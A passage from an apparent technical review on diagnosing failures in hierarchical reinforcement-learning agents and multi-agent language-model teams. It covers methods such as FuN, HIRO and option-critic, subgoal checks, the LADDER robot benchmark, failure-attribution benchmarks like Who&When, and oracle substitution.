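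Penalising every miss makes the manager cautious, so Hwang and colleagues had to add a separate exploration policy. Their planner also avoids areas where the worker has often failed. If the agent takes a long detour around a narrow corridor, the detour may be a reasonable response to a worker that used to get stuck there. This is the two-route problem again, except that the manager's information about the worker may be out of date.

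### Keeping the worker's gradients out of the manager

When the manager and worker are neural networks, ordinary training can make the manager's output stop serving as a subgoal. Training adjusts each weight according to a gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would change the result. Since the manager's output feeds into the worker, gradients can flow back from the worker's actions, through the subgoal and into the manager. In *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) blocked this path in FuN, an agent that played Atari games and explored 3D mazes.

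FuN's manager converts what the agent sees into a vector $s_t$, its own learned description of the state, and outputs a goal $g_t$, which is a direction in the space of such vectors. A linear map turns the sum of the most recent goals into a shorter vector $w_t$ of 16 numbers. The worker produces a matrix $U_t$ with one row for each possible action, and the policy is

$$\pi_t = \mathrm{SoftMax}(U_t w_t),$$

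so an action becomes more probable when its row lines up with $w_t$. The linear map has no constant term, and Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that the worker therefore cannot ignore the manager. The guarantee is weaker than it looks. If all the manager's goals have some component in common, the map can learn to pass on only that component, and the worker will receive nearly the same vector every time. And even a goal that does affect the worker's actions need not be one that the worker pursues.

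The training rules are meant to supply the pursuit. The manager's update is

$$\nabla g_t = A^M_t \, \nabla_\theta \, d_{\cos}\big(s_{t+c} - s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the manager's weights, and $A^M_t$ is the return minus the manager's prediction of it. Cosine similarity, $d_{\cos}$, is 1 for two vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. The rule uses the similarity between the goal and the direction in which the state moved over the next $c$ steps ($c$ was 10 in the experiments). The update shifts the goal towards that direction if the return was higher than predicted, and away from it if the return was lower.

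The worker receives an intrinsic reward, one that the agent generates internally, for moving in the directions the manager set:

$$r^I_t = \frac{1}{c} \sum_{i=1}^{c} d_{\cos}\big(s_t - s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\big).$$

This is the average match between each of the last $c$ goals and the movement since the manager issued it.

Unlike Dayan and Hinton's rule, the manager's update does not depend on whether the worker followed the goal. If the goal pointed north, the worker went east and the score was good, the manager learns to point east. Vezhnevets and colleagues assume that the worker's movements will cluster around the direction it was given, and show that the update is the correct policy gradient under that assumption. The intrinsic reward is supposed to make the assumption true over time. Until it does, the manager's goals may describe where successful runs tended to go without having caused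 the worker to go there.

FuN could also have been trained as one network, with the manager learning from the worker's gradients. Vezhnevets and colleagues rejected this because the goals would become "just internal latent variables of the model". The gradients would push $g_t$ towards whatever values made good actions more likely, as in any hidden layer, and nothing would tie those values to a direction of movement. The worker might still use the signal effectively, but an observer could no longer check whether the worker had done what the signal specified.

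Such a version, with the same architecture, scored significantly worse than the full system. But it also dropped the worker's intrinsic reward, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the gradients. It also measured game scores, which can't show whether the goals had lost their meaning. The argument that they had is plausible, but it rests on how the training rule works rather than on this result.

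FuN departs from reward hiding by training the worker on $R_t + \alpha R^I_t$, the outside return plus an intrinsic return weighted by $\alpha$, which is between 0 and 1. The full system played better than a version whose worker was trained on the intrinsic reward alone, although that version did better than the other reduced versions. However, including the outside return can also reward the worker for ignoring the manager's goal. Suppose the manager sets a goal in the direction of a ladder and there are points to collect in the other direction. The worker gains by collecting the points if they are worth more than $\alpha$ times the intrinsic reward it gives up. An observer would record an execution error, although the worker did what its training rewarded.

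### What each manager learns to assume about its worker

When manager and worker learn at the same time, the manager's experience becomes outdated because a subgoal that led to one state early in training leads to a different one once the worker has improved. Two methods deal with this by rewriting the manager's past subgoals, but they train the manager under different assumptions about how the worker will behave.

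Hierarchical Actor-Critic, the method Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) present in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, trains the manager as if the worker were already ideal. Suppose the manager sets point A as the subgoal, and the robot is at point B after the five actions it is allowed. The manager's memory then stores B as the subgoal, as if the manager had proposed B and an ideal worker had reached it. Levy and colleagues call this record a hindsight action transition. The manager's reward is −1 for each subgoal until the final goal is reached, whatever path the worker took, so an inefficient path doesn't count against the subgoal.

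With only these records, the manager would never train on a missed subgoal or learn anything about subgoals more than five actions away. Its estimates for those distant subgoals could be high simply because no experience had corrected them. Levy and colleagues added subgoal testing to address this. In a set fraction of cases (30% in their experiments), the worker must try to reach the subgoal using its current policy, without its usual random exploration. If it misses, the manager receives a penalty equal to the maximum number of actions allowed.

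The effect depends on why the worker missed. If the subgoal is too far away for any worker, it appears in the manager's training data only with the penalty, so the manager learns to avoid it. If an ideal worker could reach the subgoal but the actual one can't, the manager's estimate ends up between the two values, usually closer to the ideal one because the rewritten records far outnumber the tests. The training therefore mostly follows the ideal-worker standard, with some allowance for the actual worker. Judging such a manager by the actual-worker standard alone will count as errors some subgoals that its training encouraged.

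In an experiment with three-level agents, Levy and colleagues found that without the tests, the upper levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach in time. The value estimates for these subgoals were high, as expected if nothing had ever lowered them. These estimates are more informative than a drop in success alone because they show why the upper levels set bad subgoals. Penalising every miss, including those that occurred while the worker was acting partly at random, also made performance worse, probably because the managers then chose only nearby subgoals.

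HIRO rewrites old subgoals to fit the current worker. For each stored stretch of experience, it compares ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change in position that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. It keeps the candidate that would have made the current worker most likely to take the recorded actions. The manager therefore learns what its subgoals lead to with the current worker. Nachum and colleagues found that leaving out this step did little harm on easier tasks but clearly hurt performance when the ant had to push a block out of the way or use one to cross a chasm. Training the worker first and then freezing it also avoids outdated experience, but this hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, which call for different movements at different stages.

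It is not clear which assumption leads to better agents. Hierarchical Actor-Critic outperformed HIRO on three simulated robotics tasks in Levy and colleagues' experiments. But HIRO also lacked their method of learning from goals in hindsight, so the assumption about the worker may not explain the difference. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared the two styles of rewriting on a U-shaped ant maze, and HIRO's did better.

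The difference in assumptions matters more for diagnosis, because the same choice of subgoal can be a mistake for one manager and the intended result of training for another.

| Method | What happens to the manager's record when the worker misses | What the manager learns to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Feudal system (Dayan and Hinton) | No update | The worker obeys |
| FuN (Vezhnevets and colleagues) | The goal shifts towards or away from the direction actually taken | The worker will come to follow directions |
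| Hierarchical Actor-Critic (Levy and colleagues) | The state reached replaces the subgoal, and a tested miss also brings a penalty | The worker is close to ideal |
| HIRO (Nachum and colleagues) | The subgoal that best explains the actions replaces the original | The worker behaves as it does now |
| Strict Subgoal Execution (Hwang and colleagues) | Zero return, and the episode ends | A subgoal the worker misses is worth nothing |

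### Options that stop being options

Agents that learn options from the task reward alone can lose the boundary between manager and worker. Option-critic, the best-known method of this kind, trains the options' policies, their stopping rules and the policy that chooses among them to increase the return. Klissarov and colleagues describe two degenerate results. The agent may switch options at every step, so that each of the manager's choices lasts only one action, or it may run a single option throughout every episode, which leaves the manager nothing to choose.

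Both results are consistent with the training objective. An agent can solve any task of this type optimally by choosing one action at a time, so the return gives it no reason to keep longer options, and *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) concludes that options trained on return tend to disappear in the long run. According to *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020), the stopping rule favours whichever option currently looks best in a state, so only that option gets updated there, and the others fall further behind until one option dominates the whole task. The deliberation cost described earlier counteracts constant switching, but designers have to choose its size for each environment.

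Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, prove that constant switching follows from the objective itself. Option-critic adjusts the stopping probability of option $o$ in state $s$ according to

$$A(s, o) = Q(s, o) - \max_{o'} Q(s, o').$$

The current option's value minus the best option's value is never positive, because no option can be worth more than the best one. Training can therefore raise the probability of stopping but never lower it. It approaches a rule that lets an option continue only if continuing is worth strictly more than choosing again. If the manager and the stopping rule use the same value estimates, continuing is never worth more, so the option stops at every step.

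Liu and Jing ran their experiments in a grid of four rooms, the environment in which option-critic was first demonstrated. That demonstration showed that agents with more options reach the goal faster, which looked like evidence that longer-lasting behaviour helps. Liu and Jing forced the agent to choose an option again after every step. In a version of the task with a penalty of 1 for each move, going from one option to eight still cut the expected number of steps from 963 to 122. When the agent instead learned when to stop each option, the numbers were almost the same (963 and 117).

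The extra options compensated for a fault in the worker. In a given state, each option's policy tended to lock onto the first action that happened to look good and then stop learning. In one version of the task, a typical option was locked onto a wrong action in about 59% of states, no matter how many options there were. But with eight options, the chance that all of them were wrong in the same state was only 3.9%. When Liu and Jing made the options' policies explore during training, a single option solved the task in about 37 steps on average.

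They also sorted the remaining failures by module. In each state, either every option was wrong, the manager picked a wrong option when a good one was available, or it picked a good one. The manager missed a good option in 17.6% of states with two options and in 42.7% with eight. By the definitions used here, these are subgoal errors, and they greatly outnumber the states where every option was wrong. But in the version that chose again at every step, the manager was in effect choosing among eight candidate next actions. The count correctly locates the error in the manager's value estimates, but it does not show that the manager selected the wrong place to reach, because none of the options represented a place.

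The evidence comes mostly from a small grid with option-critic's original settings, which make policies settle unusually fast. In two continuous versions with neural networks, more exploration again made one option sufficient, but the effect of learned stopping varied too much to give a clear result.

### Modules without distinct roles

Training can fail to produce a division of labour even when the task has an obvious one and the network is capable of it. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 rules each. A rule might be a particular way of adding two numbers, and each example had a label identifying its rule. The modular networks had as many modules as rules, so the ideal arrangement was one module per rule.

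Mittal and colleagues compared four designs. The first was a monolithic network. In the second, each module saw the whole input and helped determine how much it would contribute to the answer. In the third, this allocation could depend only on the label. The fourth assigned each rule to its own module in advance. The networks with assigned modules usually performed best, especially when there were many rules. Those that had to learn the allocation were only slightly better than the monolithic networks. Some of their modules did several jobs while others did almost nothing, and this got worse as the number of rules increased. Basing the allocation only on the label helped a little but did not solve the problem.

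One of their measures captures how badly a network neglects its least-used module:

$$C_W = 1 - R \min_m p(m),$$

where $R$ is the number of modules and $p(m)$ is the share of the work done by module $m$. With four equally used modules, $C_W$ is 0. If one of them is never active, it is 1, even if the other three are working well.

The tasks were supervised, so the network trained on correct answers, and the modules worked in parallel, with none directing another. A manager and worker differ more from each other than these modules did, since only the worker can act. Still, the result weakens the argument that modules will take on their intended roles because doing so would improve performance. Those roles would have improved performance on these tasks, but training didn't produce them.

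Recent studies of language models raise a similar question. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each piece of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites analyses in which the router's choices matched subject areas only weakly. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) disputes that specialization is weak and finds experts with narrow jobs, such as joining fragments of words. *RouterInterp* (2026) points out that text has far more fine-grained categories than a model has experts, so each expert must serve several, and proposes that these are often unrelated. If either of the last two papers is right, experts do specialize, but labels based on subject areas, such as "medicine expert", would be wrong. A module called the manager could be mislabelled in the same way.

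### Checks to run before a diagnosis

A natural first check is to compare the manager's goals with where the agent goes. Vezhnevets and colleagues did this for the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge. For each goal they found the later frame that best matched its direction, and the matches clustered at useful places, including a ladder and a key. This is encouraging, but it can't show that the worker was following the goals. FuN's manager learns to point where successful runs went, so the two would tend to match even if the goals had no effect on the worker. Testing for an effect requires changing the goals and checking whether the worker's behavior changes.

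The simplest test is to run the worker with one subgoal held fixed, then repeat the run from the same starting point with a different subgoal and compare the worker's behaviour. Vezhnevets and colleagues recorded goals while FuN played Seaquest, a submarine game, and gave the worker one of them for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different areas, and one made it swim up for air. In a water maze, fixing a random goal for 200 steps produced distinct paths. These results show that the goals affected behaviour, but a stricter test would also measure whether the worker moved towards the subgoal it was given. In HIRO this is a distance between two positions, but in FuN it requires the manager's learned representation of the state. To test an agent with options, the observer can run each option from the same set of states.

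If the worker behaves the same way for every subgoal, it isn't using the manager's subgoals, and it isn't useful to call its failures to reach them execution errors. A version of this check takes little extra computation in HIRO, because its rewriting step already calculates how likely the worker's actions are under ten different subgoals. If all ten give about the same likelihood, either the subgoals are too similar or the worker isn't using them.

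Shuffling the subgoals tests whether the manager's choices suit the situation. The worker receives the usual variety of subgoals, but each was issued at a different time. If the agent succeeds about as often as before, the manager's choices contribute little to this task, and a bad one is unlikely to explain a failure. A large drop in success shows that the worker uses the signal, but not that the signal is a subgoal, because shuffling an arbitrary code would also cause a drop. The shuffle can also create impossible subgoals. In HIRO, for instance, "three metres north" may be sensible in a corridor but lead into a wall elsewhere. It is therefore better to exchange subgoals between similar states, or to discard those the worker could not reach.

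The rate at which the worker reaches its subgoals is more informative about whether they carry meaning, provided there is a baseline for comparison. Suppose the worker comes within the permitted distance of its subgoal 80% of the time. If it would also have come within that distance of a shuffled subgoal 75% of the time, the 80% mostly reflects a generous tolerance or subgoals that are all nearby. If the baseline is 10%, the worker is clearly pursuing the subgoal it was given. The permitted distance is a matter of judgment. Levy and colleagues set theirs by hand, and Hwang and colleagues used the threshold that determined the worker's reward.

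The reach rate calculation has to use the subgoals the manager originally issued. Hierarchical Actor-Critic stores many records rewritten so that the subgoal is identical to the result, and a reach rate calculated from those would look nearly perfect. If the worker also receives the outside reward, as in FuN, checking where it misses its subgoals can help identify the cause. Misses concentrated where the worker could gain outside reward by departing from the subgoal are more likely to come from a conflict between its rewards than from a lack of skill.

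For agents with options, the record should include how long each option runs and what share of the time each one is active. If the average length is close to one step, the manager is in effect choosing actions. If one option is active almost all the time, the manager is making hardly any choices. Mittal and colleagues' $C_W$ can flag unused options, but the options don't need to be used equally, since a good agent may rarely need some of them. A long average length doesn't show that the options matter, because a deliberation cost can produce it directly. Liu and Jing's control, which forces a new choice at every step, is more informative. If performance stays the same, the agent isn't benefiting from committing to an option.

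These checks cover only the version of the agent and the situations tested. The worker may follow subgoals well in familiar rooms but ignore them in new ones, and the failure under investigation often happens in a new one. The checks should therefore use the saved copy of the agent that failed and start from states like those in which it failed.

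## Reading the record of a failed run

Once the checks show that the worker follows its subgoals, an engineer can use the log of a failed run to find each module's errors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record each subgoal as the manager issued it, along with the time allowed and a saved copy of the state.
2. Use a program to test whether the worker reached it.
3. Test whether it was feasible, by running a reference worker from the saved state, and whether the manager could have chosen a better one.
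4. Apply a rule fixed in advance. Here, missing a feasible subgoal is an execution error, and passing over a better one is a subgoal error.

Suppose an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and leave through the exit behind it. The manager may issue four subgoals, and the worker has 10 steps for each.

| Subgoal | Did the worker reach it? | Was it feasible? | Was there a better choice? | Verdict |
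|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the key | Yes, in 8 steps | Yes | No | No error |
| 2. Go to the lamp | Yes, in 6 steps | Yes | Yes, open the door | Subgoal error |
| 3. Open the door | No | Yes, the reference worker opened it in 20 of 20 restarts | No | Execution error |
| 4. Reach the exit | No | No, the door was still closed | No | No error |

The lamp does nothing, so going there wasted the one spare subgoal. The third verdict depends on the restarts, because a single miss could be bad luck. If the actual worker opens the door in only 12 of 20 restarts from the same state, it is clearly worse than the reference worker. The fourth subgoal was impossible, but no other choice could have saved the run, because the agent still had to open the door and reach the exit with only one subgoal left. A cruder rule that counted every infeasible subgoal against the manager would wrongly report an error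 there.

The log therefore contains one error by each module. To name a single cause of the failure, the engineer needs a further rule.

### A benchmark that checks every subgoal

*LADDER* (2026), a benchmark published in October, applies most of this procedure to robot arms. It has 145 simulated tasks in which an arm moves objects such as carrots and spoons onto plates and cloths or into bins. Each subgoal is one pick-and-place action, and a task has between 1 and 10 of them. Some tasks only require putting several objects in one container, while others require following a strict order, moving an object to an intermediate location first, or leaving certain objects alone. Each system runs 2,024 episodes on two kinds of arm.

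Most of the tasks (138) form "ladders", in which a longer task keeps all the subgoals of a shorter one in the same scene and adds more. The objects stay the same size, so grasping them does not get harder as the tasks get longer. Scripted policies completed every layout in advance, which shows that the subgoals are feasible for at least one worker at the start. During an episode, a program checks each subgoal against the simulator's state.

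The manager, called an orchestrator in the benchmark, is usually a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input). In the systems with a learned worker, the manager breaks the instruction into short text subgoals, such as "put the carrot on the plate". The worker, a neural network trained on demonstrations of short tasks, turns camera images and text into arm movements.

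When the worker received the full instruction without a manager, it succeeded on 85.4% of single-subgoal tasks, 26.9% of those with two subgoals and none of those with five. One of the managers checked a camera image after each attempt and had the worker retry if the subgoal seemed unfinished. This raised success to 58.4% with two subgoals and 8.3% with five. In tests with two physical arms, the same kind of manager raised success on multi-subgoal tasks from 1.2% to 31.0% on one and from 5.6% to 58.3% on the other.

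*LADDER* also tested ten vision-language models on recorded scenes, where the worker's mistakes could not affect the result. The best two broke down 93.1% of the instructions correctly. These managers were less reliable at judging which subgoals the worker had already finished. The best model did this correctly for 70.8% of the images, with an image counted as wrong if any answer about it was wrong.

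Another test, also used in navigation and pushing tasks, was an oracle substitution, which replaces one module with a near-perfect one and keeps the other fixed. The near-perfect manager received the true subgoals and read from the simulator whether each was complete. Success over all tasks was still only 29.6%, compared with about 11% without a manager and about 25% with the best vision-language managers. This is strong evidence that the worker limits these systems' performance.

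However, 29.6% is not a strict upper limit for this worker, because the near-perfect manager had perfect information but a crude policy for using it. On two of the three task sets, it retried a failed subgoal until time ran out. On the third, it set aside most failed subgoals after a fixed number of steps, a limit chosen for the standard worker. With a slower worker, it succeeded in 22.2% of episodes, while VoLo, an ordinary manager that had to judge progress from images, succeeded in 25.6%.

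### Why verification changed the main cause of failure

For each unfinished subgoal, a program goes through twelve possible causes in a fixed order and records the first that applies. It first checks whether the robot completed the subgoal and then lost it because it picked the object up again, knocked it off its destination, or let it slide or roll away. If the robot held the object without completing the subgoal, the cause depends on how the last hold ended. The robot may have lost its grip, dropped the object on the way, run out of time while carrying it, or put it in the wrong place or slightly off target. If the robot never held the object, the plan may not have reached that subgoal, a planner may have found no plan, the gripper may have closed on nothing, or the robot may never have touched the object.

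These causes describe what happened to the object. Under a further rule, the loss is attributed to the manager if one of its decisions made the loss final. For example, the manager may have left the subgoal out of its plan, or moved on before the worker had finished and never returned to it.

The two systems whose managers did not check the worker's results lost between 32.6% and 43.4% of all subgoals by moving on too early. Adding a visual check and retries reduced this loss to 3.4%, and all the manager's errors then totaled 7.1%. *LADDER* concludes that with verification, the worker becomes the main limitation, as it often wanders without reaching the object.

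Verification changed the attribution of lost subgoals much more than their number. With the same signal for the end of an attempt, the system lost 55.5% of subgoals without verification and 53.1% with it, averaged over the three sets of tasks. Success on whole tasks rose from 21.7% to 25.0%. So a more careful manager could probably have saved only a few of the subgoals that the unverified manager abandoned. The unverified manager did move on too early, but the worker often failed again on another attempt. Both modules contributed to many of these losses, and the rule attributed them to the manager because its decision came last.

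Whether retrying counts as a manager error also depends on the attribution rule. The manager with verification never issued about 22% of all subgoals because it was still retrying earlier ones when time ran out. The benchmark does not count these unissued subgoals as manager errors. But this manager controls when to stop retrying, and it may sometimes have continued for too long. A rule that counted excessive retrying as an error would attribute some of the 22% to the manager.

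Other results support the conclusion about the worker without relying on these rules. In half of the failed episodes, the agent completed no further subgoals after the first 28% of the time allowed, so more time would probably not have helped much. PSP-Agent, which uses the same vision-language model as most of the other managers but replaces the learned worker with programmed movements, succeeded in 40.1% of episodes. GPT-Policy, in which GPT-6 Astra chooses one movement command at a time, succeeded in 62.0% and cost about $4 per episode. Neither comparison isolates the worker's effect, since these systems also plan differently and receive exact depth measurements from the simulator.

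Even a log with automatic checks has errors and gaps:

- **Placement:** recalculating 504 of the program's verdicts from the logged positions of the objects gave the same answer only 73.0% of the time. Some of the objects recorded as slightly off target may have been in the right place.
- **Verification:** when the visual check reported a subgoal as complete, it was right 88.6% of the time, but it noticed only 61.8% of completions. After a missed completion, the worker spends time on a subgoal it has already reached.
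- **Missing decisions:** GPT-Policy and one other system did not log their managers' decisions, so the program could not attribute any of their losses to the manager.
- **Rules that span subgoals:** in 2.5% of failed episodes, the robot completed every subgoal but broke a rule about the order or about which objects to leave alone. On tasks with a strict order, the figure was 32.3%.

### Two definitions of the decisive error

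Teams of language-model agents also have explicit modules. One agent may plan and give instructions while others search the web, write code or check results, and their messages form a transcript. Usually no simulator is available to test whether an agent did what it was told, so a person or another model has to judge.

A simple rule is sometimes enough to attribute a failure. In *AgentWebBench* (2026), a user agent searches for documents by contacting the content agents that host them. The failure counts as the user agent's if it never contacts an agent that hosts a correct document, and as the content agents' otherwise. Under this rule, the failure would count as the content agents' even if the user agent had sent the right one a badly worded request. *VerifyMAS* (2026) instead uses a language model to judge which agents are responsible, and the model can name several. An agent that followed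 a faulty instruction is responsible only if its own action also contributed to the failure. Similarly, a worker that reaches a bad subgoal has not made an execution error.

Most research on these teams asks for a single decisive error, meaning one agent and one step. Researchers define it in two different ways.

The rescue definition looks for the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StepFinder*, replace the action at step $t$ with a correct one, leave everything before it unchanged and let the run continue. If $Z$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and $\tau^{(t)}$ is the run with step $t$ corrected, the decisive step of a failed run is

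$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}.$$

Several corrections might each save the run. Zhu and colleagues take the earliest because an early error can cause the later ones.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the inevitability definition, under which the decisive error is the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. An early mistake is not decisive if another agent still has the job of catching it. In the paper's example, one agent makes up a fact, and two steps later a verifier fails to catch it. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to the verifier. Under the rescue definition, it would belong to the agent that made up the fact, as long as correcting the fact would have been enough to prevent the failure.

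The two definitions can also disagree about whether the manager or the worker made the decisive error. In the log with the key and the door, suppose restarts show that the worker can reliably open the door and reach the exit if it goes straight from the key to the door. Replacing the lamp with the door would then have saved the run, so under the rescue definition the decisive error is the manager's choice of subgoal 2. But after visiting the lamp, the agent still had two subgoals left, enough to open the door and leave. Failure became inevitable only when the worker missed the door, so under the inevitability definition the decisive error is the worker's failure at subgoal 3.

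Whether failure was inevitable also depends on which worker the engineer has in mind. If the actual worker could never open the door from the lamp, failure was certain once the agent had gone there, and the error would be the manager's under both definitions.

The rescue definition needs a limit on what counts as a correction, because an unusually careful instruction at the start could save many runs even if the original instruction was reasonable. The inevitability definition depends on which agent was supposed to catch which errors. In a team with a final checker, it could attribute to the checker almost every error that the checker might have caught, so the engineer would learn little about where the errors came from. The rescue definition is therefore more useful for preventing errors, and the inevitability definition is more useful for finding a safeguard that failed.

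Researchers often do not run the corrected version. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use the rescue definition but have a language model judge whether a correction would have worked. They note that this is consistent with how experts labelled the standard benchmark, Who&When.

### How accurately models read transcripts

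Who&When contains 184 transcripts of failed runs. The 126 from automatically assembled teams average 8.7 steps, and the 58 from a hand-designed team average 51.6. Experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each transcript.

The newest results come from *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026), which presents a method that works backwards from the final answer. The method links steps through handoffs between agents and through recurring distinctive numbers, names and phrases, then shows a language model the linked steps in detail and the rest in outline. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it named the right agent in 69.6% of runs and the right step in 46.2%. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the figures were 66.3% and 46.7%. When Sonnet 5.5 was given the whole transcript instead, it named the right agent almost as often (65.8%) but the right step in only 28.3% of runs.

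Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) also prompted recent models directly in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each part of the benchmark.

| Method | Automatic teams, agent | Automatic teams, step | Hand-designed team, agent | Hand-designed team, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice (Liao and colleagues) | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
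| Whole transcript, Sonnet 5.5 (Luo and colleagues) | 67.5 | 39.7 | 62.1 | 3.5 |
| CoLFA, Sonnet 5.5 (Luo and colleagues) | 71.4 | 52.4 | 65.5 | 32.8 |
| Error-propagation method, GPT-4o (Liao and colleagues) | 66.7 | 50.0 | 74.1 | 32.8 |
| Direct prompting, Opus 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 66.7 | 50.8 | 82.1 | 35.7 |

Small differences in the table mean little. Luo and colleagues gave the models the correct answer to each task, but Liao and colleagues did not. The percentages for Opus 5 are also consistent with a test set of only 28 runs from the hand-designed team, in which each run accounts for 3.6 percentage points. It is still clear that models can usually name the agent, but in long transcripts they find the exact step only about a third of the time.

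Accuracy falls further in longer runs. On LongRCA, a benchmark whose transcripts average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues' method found the exact step in 22% to 24% of runs and came within five steps of it in about a third.

Many logs leave out what each agent was told. Who&When records only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of its runs. They built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs with complete records. A model that could search the full record named the right agent 66% of the time and the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the system description, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. Recording each instruction as the agent received it therefore matters, especially for finding the step. Letting the model rerun parts of the failed run raised its accuracy on steps by only about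 three points.

Human labels are not fully reliable either. Before the TraceElephant annotators discussed their disagreements, their agreement was 0.72 for agents and 0.64 for steps, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some runs in Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, have several acceptable answers. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be defensible, particularly if a model applies the inevitability definition to labels based on the rescue definition.

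Scores can be much higher on failures that researchers create by inserting an error. For *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the words and character sequences in each step. It found 88.5% of the decisive steps in Who&When Pro, which uses inserted errors, but 27.1% in TraceElephant and 37.5% in the shorter Who&When runs, where the failures arose naturally.

The high score seems to depend heavily on superficial features of the inserted errors. The classifier still found 86.8% of them when Duan and colleagues removed the task description and masked the content words. On types of agent team not seen in training, it found 49.0%, no better than always choosing the last step (49.4%). *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also identified such features in Who&When Pro. An engineer diagnosing natural failures should give more weight to the lower scores.

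Some models may have more information about the failing step than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick out that step. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found the step in 14.3% of the shorter runs with the best prompt, while a probe found it in 47.6%. Unlike the prompted model, the probe had learned from labelled examples, which may explain part of the gap.

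For now, these methods are more useful for narrowing the search for the faulty step than for identifying it conclusively. In the shorter Who&When runs, the classifier's three highest-ranked steps included the labelled one 77.8% of the time. An engineer could correct each of the three in turn and rerun the team to see which correction makes the run succeed. Luo and colleagues have not yet tested their own method this way, so it is unknown how often correcting the step it identifies would fix the failure.

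## Replacing one module with an ideal one

Correcting a suspected step and rerunning the episode tests one choice at a time. Oracle substitution applies the same idea to a whole module over many episodes, so nobody has to judge from a transcript which step was decisive. The engineer can give the actual worker near-perfect subgoals from a source called the oracle or, if an ideal worker is available, give that worker the agent's own subgoals.

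Let $J(m, w)$ be the success rate of manager $m$ with worker $w$, and let $m^*$ and $w^*$ be ideal versions of each. Supplying ideal subgoals measures

$$J(m^*, w) - J(m, w),$$

and supplying an ideal worker measures $J(m, w^*) - J(m, w)$. These differences are informative only if everything else stays the same, including the other module's trained weights, the starting states and the time limit.

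### Ideal subgoals for a fixed worker

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, ran this experiment on HIQL, a hierarchical agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded runs. HIQL's manager proposes a state for the agent to reach a set number of steps later, and its worker chooses the actions. The tests used eight difficult mazes from OGBench, a benchmark of goal-reaching tasks. Ahn and colleagues kept the trained worker and replaced the manager with a rule that always proposed the centre of the next maze cell on the shortest path to the goal.

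HIQL succeeded less than 20% of the time on many of the mazes with its own manager, but around 90% of the time with the oracle's subgoals. The worker could evidently cover the whole route if told where to go next, and Ahn and colleagues conclude that the manager was the main bottleneck. They did not run the reverse experiment with an ideal worker.

*Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added a third condition, an agent with no manager. In its task, PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position. The goal was 50 steps from the start. The worker was a planner that used a learned model to predict where many short action sequences would lead, then picked the one predicted to end closest to its target. It succeeded 52.7% of the time when it aimed straight at the final goal, and 38.7% when a manager chose intermediate targets. When the targets were instead states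 from an expert's recorded run, the same worker succeeded 73.3% of the time.

The agent therefore did 14 points worse on this task with the manager's subgoals than with none. The expert's subgoals improved on having none by about 21 points, so using subgoals was sound, and the problem was the ones this manager chose. The worker was also partly at fault, since it still failed in about a quarter of the runs with the expert's subgoals.

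A diagnosis can also change with the difficulty of the task. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called LAGO that receives an instruction such as "reach the left of the dragon". It predicts five states between its current position and the completed task, and a planner searches for actions that lead towards them. One test used Kingdom, a grid world with walls and water, where stepping into the water ends the episode. The oracle recomputed the shortest path at every planning step and supplied evenly spaced states along it.

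| Steps to the goal | Success with predicted subgoals (%) | Success with oracle subgoals (%) | Points gained | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 97 | 100 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 84 | 98 | 14 | 2 |
| 14 | 39 | 76 | 37 | 24 |
| 18 | 8 | 39 | 31 | 61 |

Barbeau and colleagues conclude that subgoal quality is the main bottleneck at the longest distances. The results at 10 and 14 steps fit this conclusion, but at 18 steps the agent still failed 61% of the time with ideal subgoals, so most of the failures remained after the manager's errors were removed.

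They also compared two workers that received the same oracle subgoals. LAGO uses one network to predict both subgoals and the results of actions. A network of the same design trained only on the results of actions did worse, with 46% success instead of 76% at 14 steps and 15% instead of 39% at 18. The worker's quality therefore mattered a great deal on the long routes, even with perfect subgoals.

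In Kingdom, the oracle corrected any misreading of the instruction as well as any bad intermediate target, because the last of LAGO's five predicted states is the goal itself. An engineer could separate the two effects by supplying the true final state and letting the agent predict the other four.

### An ideal worker for a fixed manager

Ideal workers are usually harder to obtain than ideal subgoals. In a maze, a simulator can sometimes move the agent directly to the subgoal, but a robot that has to grasp and carry things needs a script for every skill. The ideal worker also has to follow the manager's instructions literally. If it opens a door that the manager omitted from its subgoals, it hides a subgoal error. If it can pass through walls, it makes infeasible subgoals look sensible.

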